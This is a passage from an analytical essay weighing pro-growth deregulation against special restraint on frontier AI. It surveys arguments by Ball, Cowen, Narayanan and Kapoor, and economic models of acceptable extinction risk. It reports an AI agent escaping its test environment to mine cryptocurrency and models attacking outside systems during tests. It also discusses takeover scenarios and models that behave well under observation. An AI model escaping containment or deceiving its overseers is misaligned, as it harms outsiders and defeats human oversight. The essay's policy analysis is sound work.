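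Hammond's threshold addresses the common complaint that regulation shuts out small firms. It requires tests only from companies that can spend $100 million on computing, and those companies can afford them. On most other questions he favors deregulation. He thought most proposed AI rules were premature and that the main obstacles to useful AI were older laws. He also noted that legislators wrote many of those laws expecting patchy enforcement. If AI makes enforcement cheap, old rules will become stricter in practice unless governments loosen them.

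He also argued that building superintelligence is a choice. He thought people could use advanced AI to cure diseases and make fusion power work without ever building a superintelligent system, and that only two or three American companies were racing to build one. If he is right about the cures, restraining that race would lead to far fewer deaths than Andreessen's talk of murder by delay implies. But his number of companies is out of date, as the R Street Institute's count of rivals shows, and it is harder to restrain a dozen or more companies than three.

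Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, also works to repeal the Jones Act of 1920, which requires ships carrying goods between American ports to be American-built, American-owned and mostly American-crewed. In *Repeal the Jones Act of 1920* he called it "the ultimate embodiment of our failures as a nation", because a century later the country builds almost no oceangoing ships and moves almost nothing by sea between its own ports. His policy group, Balsa Research, funds academic research on the law and on similar restrictions on dredging, and says less than 4% of domestic freight travels by water.

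Balsa Research argues that the Jones Act survives because a few shipyards and carriers gain a lot from it while everybody else loses a little, which is similar to the case against vetocracy. Balsa's staff say in *Current Thinking Around the Jones Act* that they don't lobby and that they expect market forces and outside pressure to wear the law away. In 2026 the government partly waived the law and extended the waiver to 15 November. In *You would think we would be able to keep people on a ship* (2026), Mowshowitz counted the waiver among the year's small victories.

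Mowshowitz does not object to AI products in general either. In *Monthly Roundup 39 February 2026* (2026), he wrote that it no longer surprised him that Senator Ed Markey both opposed repealing the Jones Act and attacked Waymo's driverless taxis. But when the head of OpenAI described AI's dangers as "challenges", Mowshowitz objected in *AI 161 Part 2 Every Debate on AI* that the risk is that AI "will kill everyone via various paths". More recently, in *AI #195*, published on 19 November 2026, he wrote that if trends continue, AI systems that could do all remote work or overthrow governments might arrive within a year, though they also might not.

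His two campaigns are consistent if policies are judged by whether they can be reversed. If waiving the Jones Act turns out badly, the government can let the waiver lapse, and some shipyards will have lost orders. He doesn't believe anybody could withdraw a superintelligence.

Kelsey Piper, a journalist at the online magazine The Argument, has worried about AI for longer than most people in the abundance movement. In March 2021, she made the case for AI safety on the podcast of Matthew Yglesias, another pro-housing writer. She goes further on building than Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson do in *Abundance*. In the Asterisk interview *Does Abundance Start at Home?*, she described them as "more big-government liberals than I am" and said she wanted it to be much easier for people to build on their own land.

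Yet in September 2026 she called for regulation of the leading AI companies. Piper (2026) reported in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* that OpenAI and Anthropic intend to hand most of the work of developing AI to AI systems. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The share of its research computing that goes to AI systems writing code internally had risen a hundredfold within six months. Piper expects human researchers to end up reading AI-written reports about the next generation of AI systems, with each new report arriving before they have finished the last.

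She argues that trial and error also requires time. If companies released a somewhat better model each year, she thinks, society could adapt, change course and make laws. If AI systems do two years of research in two weeks, and the only account of it comes from the systems themselves, errors may pile up faster than people can find them. She is also convinced that the public would try to stop the companies if it understood their plan. That is a guess, but it is relevant to consent, because people can't agree to a risk they haven't heard of.

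### Five cases

The argument for treating AI as an exception depends on comparing technologies by the harm they could do. Of the five compared below, the least familiar is DNA synthesis, a service in which a company makes DNA to whatever sequence a customer sends. Biologists use it every day, but someone with enough skill could also use it to assemble a dangerous virus.

| | Who bears the harm? | Can people reverse it? | Do small trials teach much? | Who can say no beforehand? |
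|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apartment block | Neighbours and nearby tenants | Mostly | Yes, from every existing building | Planners, elected officials, and neighbours who appeal or sue |
| Reactor | People living around it or downwind | Only over decades, within one region | Yes, from prototypes and tests of parts | The federal licensing agency, state regulators and sometimes state law |
| Drug | Mostly patients who chose to take it | Officials can withdraw the drug but can't undo every injury | Yes, with dozens of volunteers first and thousands later | One main agency, plus the ethics boards that approve trials |
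| DNA synthesis | Possibly everybody | No, if a virus spreads | Very little | The supplier, if it checks the order |
| Frontier training run | Outsiders, possibly everybody | Not once copies are out of the company's hands | Partly | In America, hardly anybody outside the company |

The number of people who can block a project has little to do with how much harm it could cause. The tower at 469 Stevenson Street could, at worst, have displaced poorer tenants, a real loss to them, yet its opponents had several chances to stop it. An American company can start training a frontier model without anyone's permission. Vetoes accumulate where people nearby have the time and legal standing to object. A person can therefore consistently want fewer vetoes over housing and more over AI.

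Nuclear power complicates the case for treating AI as an exception. In the 1970s its opponents argued that a meltdown would do lasting harm to people who had never agreed to the plant, and Chernobyl proved them right about this in 1986. Authorities eventually moved some 350,000 people, and the land closest to the reactor is still closed. Pro-growth writers still think the opponents were wrong to oppose nuclear power, because coal killed far more people in the meantime. If permanent harm to people who didn't consent were enough to justify an exception, it would also justify the restrictions on nuclear power that these writers spend much of their time attacking. The AI argument therefore depends on the stronger claim that an accident could be too big for anybody to recover and do better next time.

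Most people at risk from a drug have agreed to take it, although the babies whom thalidomide harmed had not. Companies can also learn a lot by testing a drug on a few dozen volunteers. DNA synthesis has no comparable test, because a supplier can fill a million harmless orders without learning anything about the one customer who wants a weapon. To find out how good suppliers' checks were, MIT researchers including Kevin Esvelt sent 38 suppliers disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 shipped them.

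Almost nobody in this dispute objects to better screening of DNA orders, although it is a form of prior restraint. Software can do most of the screening, the rule applies only when someone orders DNA, and the burden on honest customers is small. DNA screening shows that an advance check can be narrow and fast, but AI has no equivalent to the list of dangerous sequences used to check DNA orders.

AI companies learn a good deal by training small models to predict how well a large one will perform overall. They learn less about what a model will do once it is capable enough to recognise a test, and in 2026 testing harmed outsiders. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) describes badly designed experiments that summer in which AI models attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and government websites in Australia and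 the United States. The companies had not yet released the models, so a rule requiring approval before release would have come too late. MacCarthy and Beier therefore want rules for the development process.

People who doubt that AI is an exception can point out that everybody survived. The companies disclosed the attacks and can now change their procedures, as trial and error requires. But the victims had no part in the experiments, and the companies had not expected to harm them. How reassuring the outcome is depends on whether the next failures will be about as large or much larger.

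### Whether AI is a normal technology

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, published in May, Thompson (2026) traces the most urgent disputes over AI policy to one disagreement, about whether AI is "normal". Two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, had framed the question in these terms a year earlier in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By their definition, normal technologies include electricity and the internet, which change almost everything, but over decades, because people have to turn inventions into products and organisations have to restructure around them. They expect people to stay in charge throughout, with controlling AI systems becoming a growing part of their jobs.

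If that is right, there is no special reason to restrict AI in advance. Narayanan and Kapoor consider a thought experiment in which a superintelligent system, told to make paperclips, seizes the world's resources to make more of them. They reply that nobody would give such power to an untested system, because companies extend trust in steps and bad systems fail while little is at stake. They argue that a company would switch off and redesign a robot that broke traffic laws or stole to fetch paperclips quickly, long before letting it run a factory.

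Small tests could miss a system that behaves well only because it is waiting for a bigger opportunity. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but they treat it as an engineering problem. They say developers can examine a model's internal workings, use other AI systems to catch deception, and put safeguards around whatever the model controls. That seems a reasonable hope against a system about as capable as its examiners. They doubt that a far more capable system is even a coherent idea, so their confidence that deception can be managed depends on a disputed prediction about how capable AI will become.

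Piper's reporting weakens another part of Narayanan and Kapoor's account. They expect adoption to be slow because hospitals, banks and factories are slow to change. An AI company that uses its own models to build the next ones doesn't face that delay. The rest of the economy could adopt AI as slowly as it adopted electricity while the most dangerous work moved much faster inside a few firms.

They also argue that catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system does enormous harm by acting against its makers' intentions, should count for less than other dangers because it is "speculative". By this they mean that the true danger may be zero and that further research could show whether it is. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question. By contrast, no amount of research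 will reveal whether a nuclear war will happen.

The definition is useful, but the asteroid comparison is incomplete. Measuring an asteroid doesn't bring it closer, but people may have to build very capable AI to learn some of what they most need to know about it, such as whether it would still accept correction. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects rapid progress, rejects six claims, including the idea that speculative risks should be set aside.

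Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to focus on resilience, the capacity to absorb a shock and recover. They oppose nonproliferation, meaning attempts to keep powerful AI in few hands. They acknowledge that the two can conflict. Making powerful models widely available helps defenders if AI is a normal technology, but makes a superintelligence harder to contain if it isn't, and they doubt that a compromise would work. They also argue that the state in a liberal democracy shouldn't limit people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They think this principle motivated many of the scholars and "advocates for progress" who opposed California's AI safety bill in 2024. Both sides therefore appeal to consent, either on behalf of people who might die in an accident they never agreed to risk or on behalf of people who would lose a freedom because of a forecast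 they don't believe.

Thompson called the Princeton essay one of the wisest things written about AI and accepted much of its economics. In May 2026 growth was average, unemployment was under 5%, and employment and wages were rising for radiologists, whom people had expected AI to replace. Then he asked what would follow if the essay was wrong. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had estimated a 60% chance that AI systems would be improving themselves by 2028. Cars changed the world, Thompson wrote, but "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses." He concluded that AI is abnormal. Thompson, who co-wrote *Abundance*, therefore supported the idea that government might have to stop companies from selling some products because they are too dangerous.

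Narayanan and Kapoor answered him in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They conceded that slow adoption doesn't protect against criminals, who don't have to reorganise a company before doing harm. But they thought restrictions would fail in practice. Nuclear treaties can control enriched uranium because it is hard to make, while the techniques for building AI are widely known and rivals catch up within months. To keep the restrictions effective, governments would have to keep expanding them, even to models that anybody can download. In the 1990s the American government tried to limit encryption software because criminals might use it, but encryption later made online banking possible.

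They judge how extraordinary an intervention is by whether it acts before any harm has appeared, whether it burdens people who aren't the wrongdoers, and whether it bypasses the ordinary process of making law. A voluntary test before release ranks low on that scale. The objection about bypassing the law counts heavily against an administration that withdraws a model on its own authority, as happened in June 2026, but doesn't apply to a statute that Congress passes. Someone who accepts the argument for treating AI as an exception could take their advice and insist on legislation.

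They explain why governments turn to emergency powers with an argument from the abundance movement. The defences they prefer, such as patching hospital computers and screening DNA orders, need many agencies to cooperate, while the president alone can issue an order to one AI company. They describe American government as hobbled by "decades of accumulating veto points and creeping proceduralism". If they are right, the reforms that would get apartments built faster would also make it easier to prepare for AI without drastic measures, so people on both sides of the AI debate have a reason to support those reforms.

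### Ball's doubts, and the replies to him

Dean Ball, a senior policy adviser on AI in the Trump White House until 2025, has a different objection to treating AI as an exception. He now works at Hammond's think tank but disagrees with Hammond about how dangerous superintelligence would be. In *2023*, a 2026 essay named for the year he formed his views, Ball strongly suspects that people will build machines more intelligent than themselves within a decade. He claims that even a hostile one with no special safeguards would fail to take over the world.

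He defines intelligence as the ability to find patterns in data, and argues that many things can't be worked out from patterns, no matter how intelligent the observer is. He borrows the scientist Stephen Wolfram's term "computational irreducibility" for processes that nobody can predict faster than they unfold. A superintelligence shown a map of a dry planet that is about to gain an atmosphere still couldn't say exactly where every river would run in fifty years. Science and business advance by experiment, which takes time and money. Much knowledge also isn't written down. No single employee of TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, knows how to make its most advanced chips, because the knowledge is spread across the company.

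Ball argues that an AI takeover would need capital, success in unpredictable systems, hidden knowledge and a way past many human checks. Any of these might be manageable alone, but he thinks the combination makes an existential catastrophe "highly unlikely". He says he would support a ban on AI development if he believed an AI system could master molecular engineering overnight.

*It's Time to Take Existential Risk from AI Seriously*, a reply by a blogger named Alon, argues that the obstacles are smaller. On capital, it cites ROME, an AI agent from researchers linked to Alibaba that broke out of its test environment during training and began mining cryptocurrency without being told to. On secrets, it cites nine TSMC engineers who were caught in 2025 after taking more than a thousand photographs of confidential diagrams. On human checks, it argues that people already fall for far weaker systems.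 The TSMC example weakens Ball's argument less than it seems to, since a thousand photographs are still a long way from a working factory, which was Ball's point.

Alon also imagines ten thousand copies of a superintelligence, each thinking ten times as fast as a person, in a data centre while the rest of the world stands still. In one day they would do about 274 years of thinking. But they couldn't run laboratory experiments while the world was frozen, and Ball says intelligence can't replace experiments. The thought experiment therefore leaves open how much they could achieve by thinking alone.

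The better objection is that Ball requires too much of an AI system. To overpower people, it would only have to do better than they do, and people run armies and chip factories even though they can't predict rivers either. One reader commenting under Ball's essay asked him to say which economically useful tasks AI will never be able to do. If there are none, the reader argued, a world in which machines do all the work, including building more machines, has already overcome the obstacles he lists. The LessWrong post *What if superintelligence is just weak* adds that people may simply let AI run the factories, laboratories and armed forces that a hostile system would otherwise have to seize.

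Ball himself imagines a similar future, in which a model called Claude 10 is so deeply embedded in American infrastructure that nobody can picture life with it switched off. He asks how much harder it would then be to align Claude 11, which would have learned from its training data how much people depended on its predecessor. His answer is "We do not know." In that world, AI systems would already have the capital and the inside knowledge, and they would already be part of the human checks.

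His remaining defence is that people will keep alignment on track as they go. He expects them to muddle through with steady improvements and never "solve" it, and he thinks companies will pay for those improvements because customers want a system whose judgement they can trust. Alon replies that customers can see only good behaviour under observation, which is not the same as good aims, and that muddling through works only while people can still recover from a failure. People might not notice when they could no longer recover.

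Ball expects malicious use of AI to cause deaths, perhaps on a catastrophic scale, and criticises the "anti-doom" crowd for dismissing every unfamiliar risk. He opposes bans and pauses. He also opposes government deciding what values a model should have, which he regards as a matter of free speech. He and Hammond could still agree on rules about testing and disclosure. They differ over how sure one must be before development continues. Ball is highly confident that a takeover would fail, and that is enough for him to let development continue. Alon also wants reasonable confidence that the catastrophe won't happen, but doesn't believe that Ball or anybody else has it.

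## Whether the risk can be given a number, and what follows if it can

Tyler Cowen agrees that nobody can be sure how advanced AI will turn out, but he thinks people should build it anyway. He made this argument in a March 2023 blog essay, published two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4 and later republished by The Free Press. Cowen (2023) wrote that, for most Americans alive today, their country has always dominated much of the world and no technology has radically changed how people live. He expected AI to bring such a change, and thought that events in Ukraine and Taiwan might end American dominance.

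Cowen mainly compares AI to the printing press. Nobody in Gutenberg's time could have foreseen the effects of the press, which included the scientific revolution but also the Wars of Religion and, much later, the spread of Lenin's and Hitler's writings. Cowen thinks anyone who could replay history would still want the press.

Tyler Cowen concluded that "radical agnosticism is the correct response" to predictions of catastrophe, since any specific story about the distant future is unlikely, including the one in which AI kills everyone. He also argued that people grow gloomier the longer they reason about an open future, because it is easier to describe how something gets destroyed than how a whole society will adapt. He still favoured work on alignment and had funded some of it through his grant programme, Emergent Ventures.

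An obvious objection is that people shouldn't go ahead with AI without knowing whether it is safe, just as they wouldn't board a plane without knowing whether it could land. Cowen answered that the long period of calm will end whatever Americans decide, and that a country that turned AI down would go through the upheaval without the benefits. He also feared that China would build the technology if America waited, and he saw no prospect of an international agreement.

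### Not knowing and being safe

Scott Alexander replied within days in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, published on Astral Codex Ten. The fallacy is to conclude that something will be fine because nobody can predict it. Alexander considered three better arguments that Cowen's essay might be making, and tested them on an imaginary case in which an alien starship a hundred miles long is approaching Earth.

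Alexander considered three things Cowen might have meant. The first was that humanity should assume a low risk because no invention has ever wiped it out. Alexander replied that there is no record of alien starships to consult either, and that anyone can pick a more frightening precedent. By his count, a more intelligent species has arisen from an earlier human-like one about a dozen times, and each time the earlier species disappeared. The second possibility was that extinction is only one of a hundred possible outcomes and therefore has about a 1% chance. But inventing dozens of stories about the starship, in which the aliens are traders, missionaries or long dead, doesn't make them any less likely to be hostile. The third was that people should treat a danger as zero until somebody proves it. Some doctors did this early in the COVID pandemic, when they could find no study of whether the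 virus spread between people and told the public there was no evidence that it did.

Alexander estimated a 33% chance that AI would cause human extinction. He complained that Cowen's phrase "a distant possibility" could mean 1% or 33%, so it did not commit Cowen to a definite claim.

Alexander is right that ignorance isn't evidence of safety. His objection also counts against Cowen's optimism, because Cowen expected the good from AI to outweigh the bad considerably, yet he says nobody can foresee that future. Cowen's essay depends on the claim that there is no safe way to stand still, which he could make without appealing to uncertainty.

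Zvi Mowshowitz answered the essay almost paragraph by paragraph. He agreed about the printing press and nearly every other invention, and added that most of the technologies people have suppressed would probably have been good too. But he denied that an AI catastrophe is a "specific scenario" of the kind Cowen thought unlikely. In his view, systems that think better and faster than people and can copy themselves will take control of the future unless something prevents it, and most of the futures they might choose would have no place for humans. He argued that people can predict this without knowing the details, just as someone who watched the first humans use fire could have correctly guessed that they would come to dominate other animals.

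That is a better reply than Alexander's because it includes a reason to expect harm. But it depends on a claim about what very capable systems would do, and Ball, Narayanan and Kapoor all reject that claim. Neither Cowen nor Mowshowitz can settle whether it is true by arguing about uncertainty in general.

Mowshowitz also discussed the plane analogy, saying that if everybody had to fly eventually, he would spend the time before departure on aircraft safety. On China, he imagined a 50% chance of extinction if America builds the technology quickly and a 75% chance if China does. He allowed that America should perhaps go ahead in that case, but said its leaders should admit that they are taking a 50% risk and not treat an unmeasured danger as almost zero.

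Cowen's essay ended by claiming that Americans had designed, or at least tolerated, a decentralised society so that they could take such plunges. Alexander replied that they had designed it for "excellence at strangling innovation" and had now met a problem that called for obstructionists. He was joking, but the pro-growth writers who make an exception for AI hold a milder version of his view.

### Asking for models and markets

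Economists call uncertainty "Knightian", after Frank Knight, when nobody can attach a meaningful probability to the outcome. Cowen's agnosticism resembles this, but such uncertainty is no more a reason to go ahead than to stop. Jason Crawford's preference for testing and monitoring suits Knightian uncertainty better, because people can agree to do both without agreeing on a probability.

Cowen has asked people worried about AI risk for the kinds of evidence economists trust. In May 2023, on the EconTalk episode *Tyler Cowen on the Risks and Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, he said that they needed a more convincing case and were too willing to give up freedom and strengthen the state over an uncertain risk. He wanted a formal model like those climate scientists publish and criticise. He has also asked people who expect doom whether they are betting against the stock market.

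Interest rates are a better test of beliefs about extinction than a bet against the market, because nobody would be alive after an extinction to collect on the bet. If many investors expected either extinction or enormous wealth within a few decades, they would have less reason to save. They would borrow and spend more, and long-term interest rates would climb steeply. In 2023 those rates were far below the level that either belief would imply. This counts against both Mowshowitz's forecast and Cowen's, since Cowen was predicting the biggest technological change in living memory.

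The economists Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, supplied a formal model of the danger, and revised it in April 2026. "P(doom)" is the common shorthand for a person's probability that AI leads to human extinction or a comparable disaster. They split it into four probabilities:

- *p₁*, that AI able to do all economically valuable work better than people arrives within some period;
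- *p₂*, that such AI then takes over the most important decisions;
- *p₃*, that its goals conflict with human flourishing when it does;
- *p₄*, that its goals are good at first but nobody can correct them when they later prove wrong.

Disaster can come through bad goals at the start or through goals that go wrong later, so

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

In the "Radically Agnostic" case, all four probabilities are 50%. The first route then has a 12.5% chance and the second 6.25%, for a total of nearly 19%. That is a substantial risk, but ignorance alone doesn't imply that figure. Someone who asked only whether AI will cause a catastrophe would get 50%, following Alexander's rule that a statement one knows nothing about deserves 50%. Splitting the arrival of such AI into two uncertain steps would instead give about 9%. The answer depends on how people divide up the question, which supports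 Cowen's suspicion of numbers reached by reasoning alone.

Growiec and Prettner admit that their inputs are guesses. No one has asked experts for the four probabilities separately, so Growiec and Prettner chose combinations that reproduce the totals experts have given in public. Those totals range from under 0.01% for Yann LeCun to over 95% for Yudkowsky, with about 50% for Geoffrey Hinton, who like LeCun is a pioneer of modern AI. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have mentioned figures of roughly 10% to 25%. In March 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of near-total extinction by 2100 at about 5%, with AI responsible for about three of those five percentage points, though they know that no one would be around to penalize a forecast that proved too low.

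There is a model to answer Cowen's request, but it can't be tested the way climate models can. Climate scientists can check their equations against more than a century of temperatures, but there is no record of AI takeovers to check these probabilities against. The Book Haven's *Tyler Cowen* quotes an interview in which Cowen said he had never been convinced AI would "rise up and destroy the world".

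### The highest risk worth taking

Even people who can't agree on the probability can ask how high it would have to be before they refused. Suppose somebody has to decide, once and on everyone's behalf, whether to build advanced AI. Let V₀ be the total value of the future without it, V₁ the value of the future if people build it and survive, and δ (delta) the chance that building it kills everybody. Extinction has a value of zero. Building then yields V₁ with probability 1 − δ and nothing otherwise, so the gamble is worth taking if

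(1 − δ)V₁ ≥ V₀

Rearranging gives the highest acceptable risk, δ*:

δ* = 1 − V₀/V₁

The highest acceptable risk is 50% if AI would make the future twice as valuable, and just under 5% if AI would make it only 5% more valuable.

Cowen's point about standing still affects V₀. In Mowshowitz's example, the Chinese system would bring a 75% chance of extinction, so if the United States refused to build its own, only a quarter of the future's value would remain. The formula would then justify the United States in accepting almost any extinction risk below 75%. Anybody who argues from the race with China therefore needs to estimate how likely China is to go ahead and how much more dangerous its system would be.

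### Jones's gamble

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) calculated how much risk might be acceptable. In his simpler model, people can run advanced AI for as many years as they like. Each year raises consumption per person by 10%, five times the average American growth rate of the past 150 years, and carries a 1% chance of killing everybody. Jones says he made up the risk figure. To simplify the calculation, he treats all the growth and danger as arriving at once.

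He compares the two using how much people value their own lives. Americans' choices about risk, such as the extra pay they want for dangerous work, suggest that they value a life at around $10 million. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that is $250,000 a year, or about six times average consumption of $40,000. A 1% chance of losing a year of life is then as bad as losing about 6% of a year's consumption. The AI adds 10% to consumption, so people should run it.

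As people grow richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to their consumption. They should stop when it reaches ten times consumption, because the expected loss from a 1% risk then equals the 10% that the AI adds. How soon that happens depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks, which economists call the curvature of utility and measure with γ (gamma). At γ = 1 (logarithmic utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. The value of a year of life then rises from six to ten times consumption only when consumption has grown by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, which takes 40 years at 10% growth. The chance of surviving 40 years of 1% annual risk is e^(−0.4), about 67%, so people would be taking about a one-in-three chance of extinction.

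In the same units, well-being is 6 before the gamble and 10 for those who survive it. With a 0.67 chance of survival, expected well-being is 6.7, so accepting a one-in-three chance of human extinction raises it by about 12%. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, a year of running the AI adds 10% to consumption but carries a risk equivalent to losing 12%, and people should never switch it on. Jones invented the risk figure, and this small change to it reduces the recommended period of rapid growth from 40 years to none.

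At γ = 2, well-being has an upper limit. Present-day Americans are at 6, and unlimited wealth would raise them only to 7. Jones finds that in this case people should run the AI for four and a half years, become 57% richer, and accept a total risk of about 4%.

His second model is closer to the single choice described above. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. AI raises growth to 10%, or, in an extreme case, makes everyone infinitely rich at once. It might also halve the death rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200. These are the highest extinction risks that he finds acceptable:

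| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

The move from 6 to the ceiling of 7 would by itself justify a risk of one in seven, or about 14%. But people would also have grown richer without AI. With Jones's figures for growth and discounting, this halves the gain, which lowers the justified risk for infinite wealth to 7.1%.

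Longer lives change the result because their value doesn't run into that ceiling. Each extra dollar is worth less to people as they get richer, but an extra year of life is worth at least as much to the rich as to the poor. Jones describes lower mortality as "in the same units" as extinction risk. This is a more careful version of Marc Andreessen's argument that delay kills people, and the strongest case for taking a large gamble.

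The 29% in the table assumes that the longer lives are impossible without a superintelligence, which Samuel Hammond disputes. If the death rate would halve with or without one, the figure drops to about 4%, because only the extra money is left to justify the risk. Jones also treats the choice as now or never, though he notes that waiting may be better if the risk will fall. By his own figures for γ = 2 and longer lives, a ten-year delay removes about 6% of the future's total value, so waiting would be worthwhile if ten years of safety work could eliminate a risk larger than that.

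Giving future generations more weight can either lower or raise the acceptable risk from AI. If AI brings only wealth, the acceptable risk falls towards zero, since those generations would lose everything for the sake of a limited gain. If AI also lengthens lives, the extra years add up over so many generations that Jones's limit rises above 90%. Few people would accept a risk that high. Jones acknowledges that his method treats a 10% chance that everybody dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, and that many would think extinction much worse.

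### Why the other estimate is so much lower

Growiec and Prettner make the same comparison and accept far less risk. In one of their central cases, γ is 1.5, the value of future well-being shrinks by 3% a year, and AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30%. The highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction is 0.28% in that case. It rises to 45% at γ = 1 and falls to about one in 87,000 at γ = 2.

Their figures differ from Jones's mostly because of an assumption about how good life already is. A different view of how dangerous AI is can't explain the gap, because the formula gives the same acceptable risk whatever the actual risk is. Their tables imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the level at which life would be barely worth living. At γ = 1.5, this means that people already enjoy more than 99% of the greatest well-being possible, so AI can add almost nothing. It also makes a year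 of life worth about 430 years of consumption, against Jones's six. For an average American that would be roughly $17 million a year, far more than people's choices about dangerous jobs imply. Replacing 430 with Jones's six, and changing nothing else, raises the acceptable risk in the same case from 0.28% to about 16%.

Jones's assumption is the better one on this point, since he took it from evidence about what people do. But the lower figure may be closer to the truth for a different reason. Growiec and Prettner point out that people may accept risks to their own lives partly because others will live on, and that evolution would favour a stronger aversion to dangers that threaten everyone at once. Studies of pay for dangerous jobs can't measure that aversion.

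They also consider AI that brings a boom but is certain to kill everyone later. In the same central case, the planner would accept this outcome if extinction came at least 196 years after the takeover. At a discount rate of 3%, the well-being of people living then counts for less than 0.3% as much as that of people alive today. Using these models to set policy means taking a position, even if unintentionally, on what people owe their descendants.

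Nobody will make the decision in the way the models describe. Growiec and Prettner expect it to be made by a few political leaders and company heads. These people's careers suggest an unusual tolerance for risk, and competition may make them feel forced to gamble. Some of the company heads have put the risk at 10% to 25%, which is well above Jones's limit of 4.9% for wealth alone at γ = 2 but below his 29% for wealth with longer lives. By his numbers, their conduct makes sense only if they expect AI to extend life enormously, value money more than most estimates suggest, or believe that somebody else would build it anyway.

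### What safety is worth

People who disagree about whether to build advanced AI may still agree on paying to make it safer. *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (Jones 2025) begins with the COVID pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4% of a year's output to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think the danger from AI is at least that large.

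Putting a dollar value on life gives a similar answer. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000, which is more than the United States produces per person in a year. If the danger is spread over two decades, this could justify spending 5% of national output every year, provided the spending prevents the danger. In most of the cases that Jones models, the best level of spending is at least 1% of output a year, even if people care nothing for future generations. For the United States, that is more than $300 billion a year.

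People need to agree on much less to accept this result than to decide whether to go ahead. Someone who puts the risk at 1% and thinks Yudkowsky's figure is absurd should still want far more spending on safety. The result's weak point is its condition that the spending reduces risk. No one has measured how much risk a billion dollars of alignment research removes, and a government could spend enormous sums without making anyone safer.

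### Whether going faster is safer

Jones, Growiec and Prettner all assume that a world without advanced AI faces no risk of extinction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, drop that assumption because nuclear weapons and engineered germs already exist. Philip Trammell is an economist, and Leopold Aschenbrenner is a former OpenAI employee whose essay on the race to superintelligence circulated widely in 2024. In their model, every year brings some chance of a final catastrophe, which they call the hazard rate, and long-term survival depends on the sum of those chances over all future years.

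If technology stopped advancing, the hazard rate would stay where it is, and sooner or later the catastrophe would happen. If a shock returned the world to 1924, life might be safer for a while, but people would have to get through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again, and if this happened enough times they would fail. Humanity survives in the long run only if the hazard rate eventually falls towards zero.

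Faster progress can help in two ways. People spend less time in each dangerous stage, and they get rich sooner, which makes them readier to pay for safety. In the main model, the hazard rate is

hazard = constant × A^α × x^β

where A is the level of technology and x is the share of possible consumption that people keep for themselves and don't give up for safety. Better technology raises the hazard and greater sacrifice lowers it. They assume that β is larger than α, so that if people hold their consumption steady and put all new wealth into safety, the hazard falls. A poor society consumes everything it can and its danger grows. A rich one gains little from more consumption and gives up an increasing share of it, so the danger shrinks. Economists call a rise and fall of this shape a Kuznets curve, a term they often use for pollution. It brings lasting safety only if γ is greater than 1,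 so the quickly diminishing value of money that made Jones cautious is what makes this model hopeful.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give a numerical example in which the hazard rate today is 0.1% a year and the chance of surviving indefinitely is about 65%. If technology suddenly jumped ahead by ten years, people would skip the danger of those years, which adds up to about 1.1%, and the chance of survival would rise to about 65.7%.

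That is a small gain for ten years of progress. If the technology behind the leap added a one-off extinction risk of more than about 1.1%, the leap would make the world less safe overall. The heads of leading AI companies have given estimates around ten times as high. The example therefore offers little reassurance to anyone who shares those estimates, though it is a good argument for faster progress in fields without such a risk.

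Pro-growth writers have welcomed the paper. James Pethokoukis, writing in Faster, Please!'s *AI acceleration*, took it as support for his view that slowing AI "may be the biggest risk of all", though he also reported Jones's contrary result. When a new version appeared in December 2025, Cowen posted its abstract on his blog with only the comment "Self-recommending" (Marginal Revolution's *Existential Risk and Growth*, 2025). In that version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is usually above zero and "may easily be high". Up to that rate, faster growth also brings more safety, but beyond it people have to choose between the two. The abstract gives no reason to think that a race to superintelligence would stay below that rate.

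Several of the model's assumptions look doubtful for AI. The first is that the danger comes from a technology's existence. This is true of nuclear weapons, so it makes sense to hurry towards better protection against them, but the danger of superintelligence lies mainly in creating it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also examine this kind of risk and find that speed has no clear effect on it. If each new step is equally dangerous at any pace, as in Jones's model, going faster doesn't change the total risk as long as people eventually take every step. If haste makes each step more dangerous, going faster raises the total risk unless people respond with enough extra care. Kelsey Piper worries about this second case with automated AI research.

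The main result also assumes that governments respond sensibly as danger grows. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show what can happen otherwise, using a case in which safety measures improve steadily with time, however fast technology moves. If technology grows slowly enough, the total risk stays limited and people may survive for ever. If its growth speeds up past a certain point, a catastrophe becomes certain. Alignment research may depend on time in this way if some of it takes years of study that money can't shorten.

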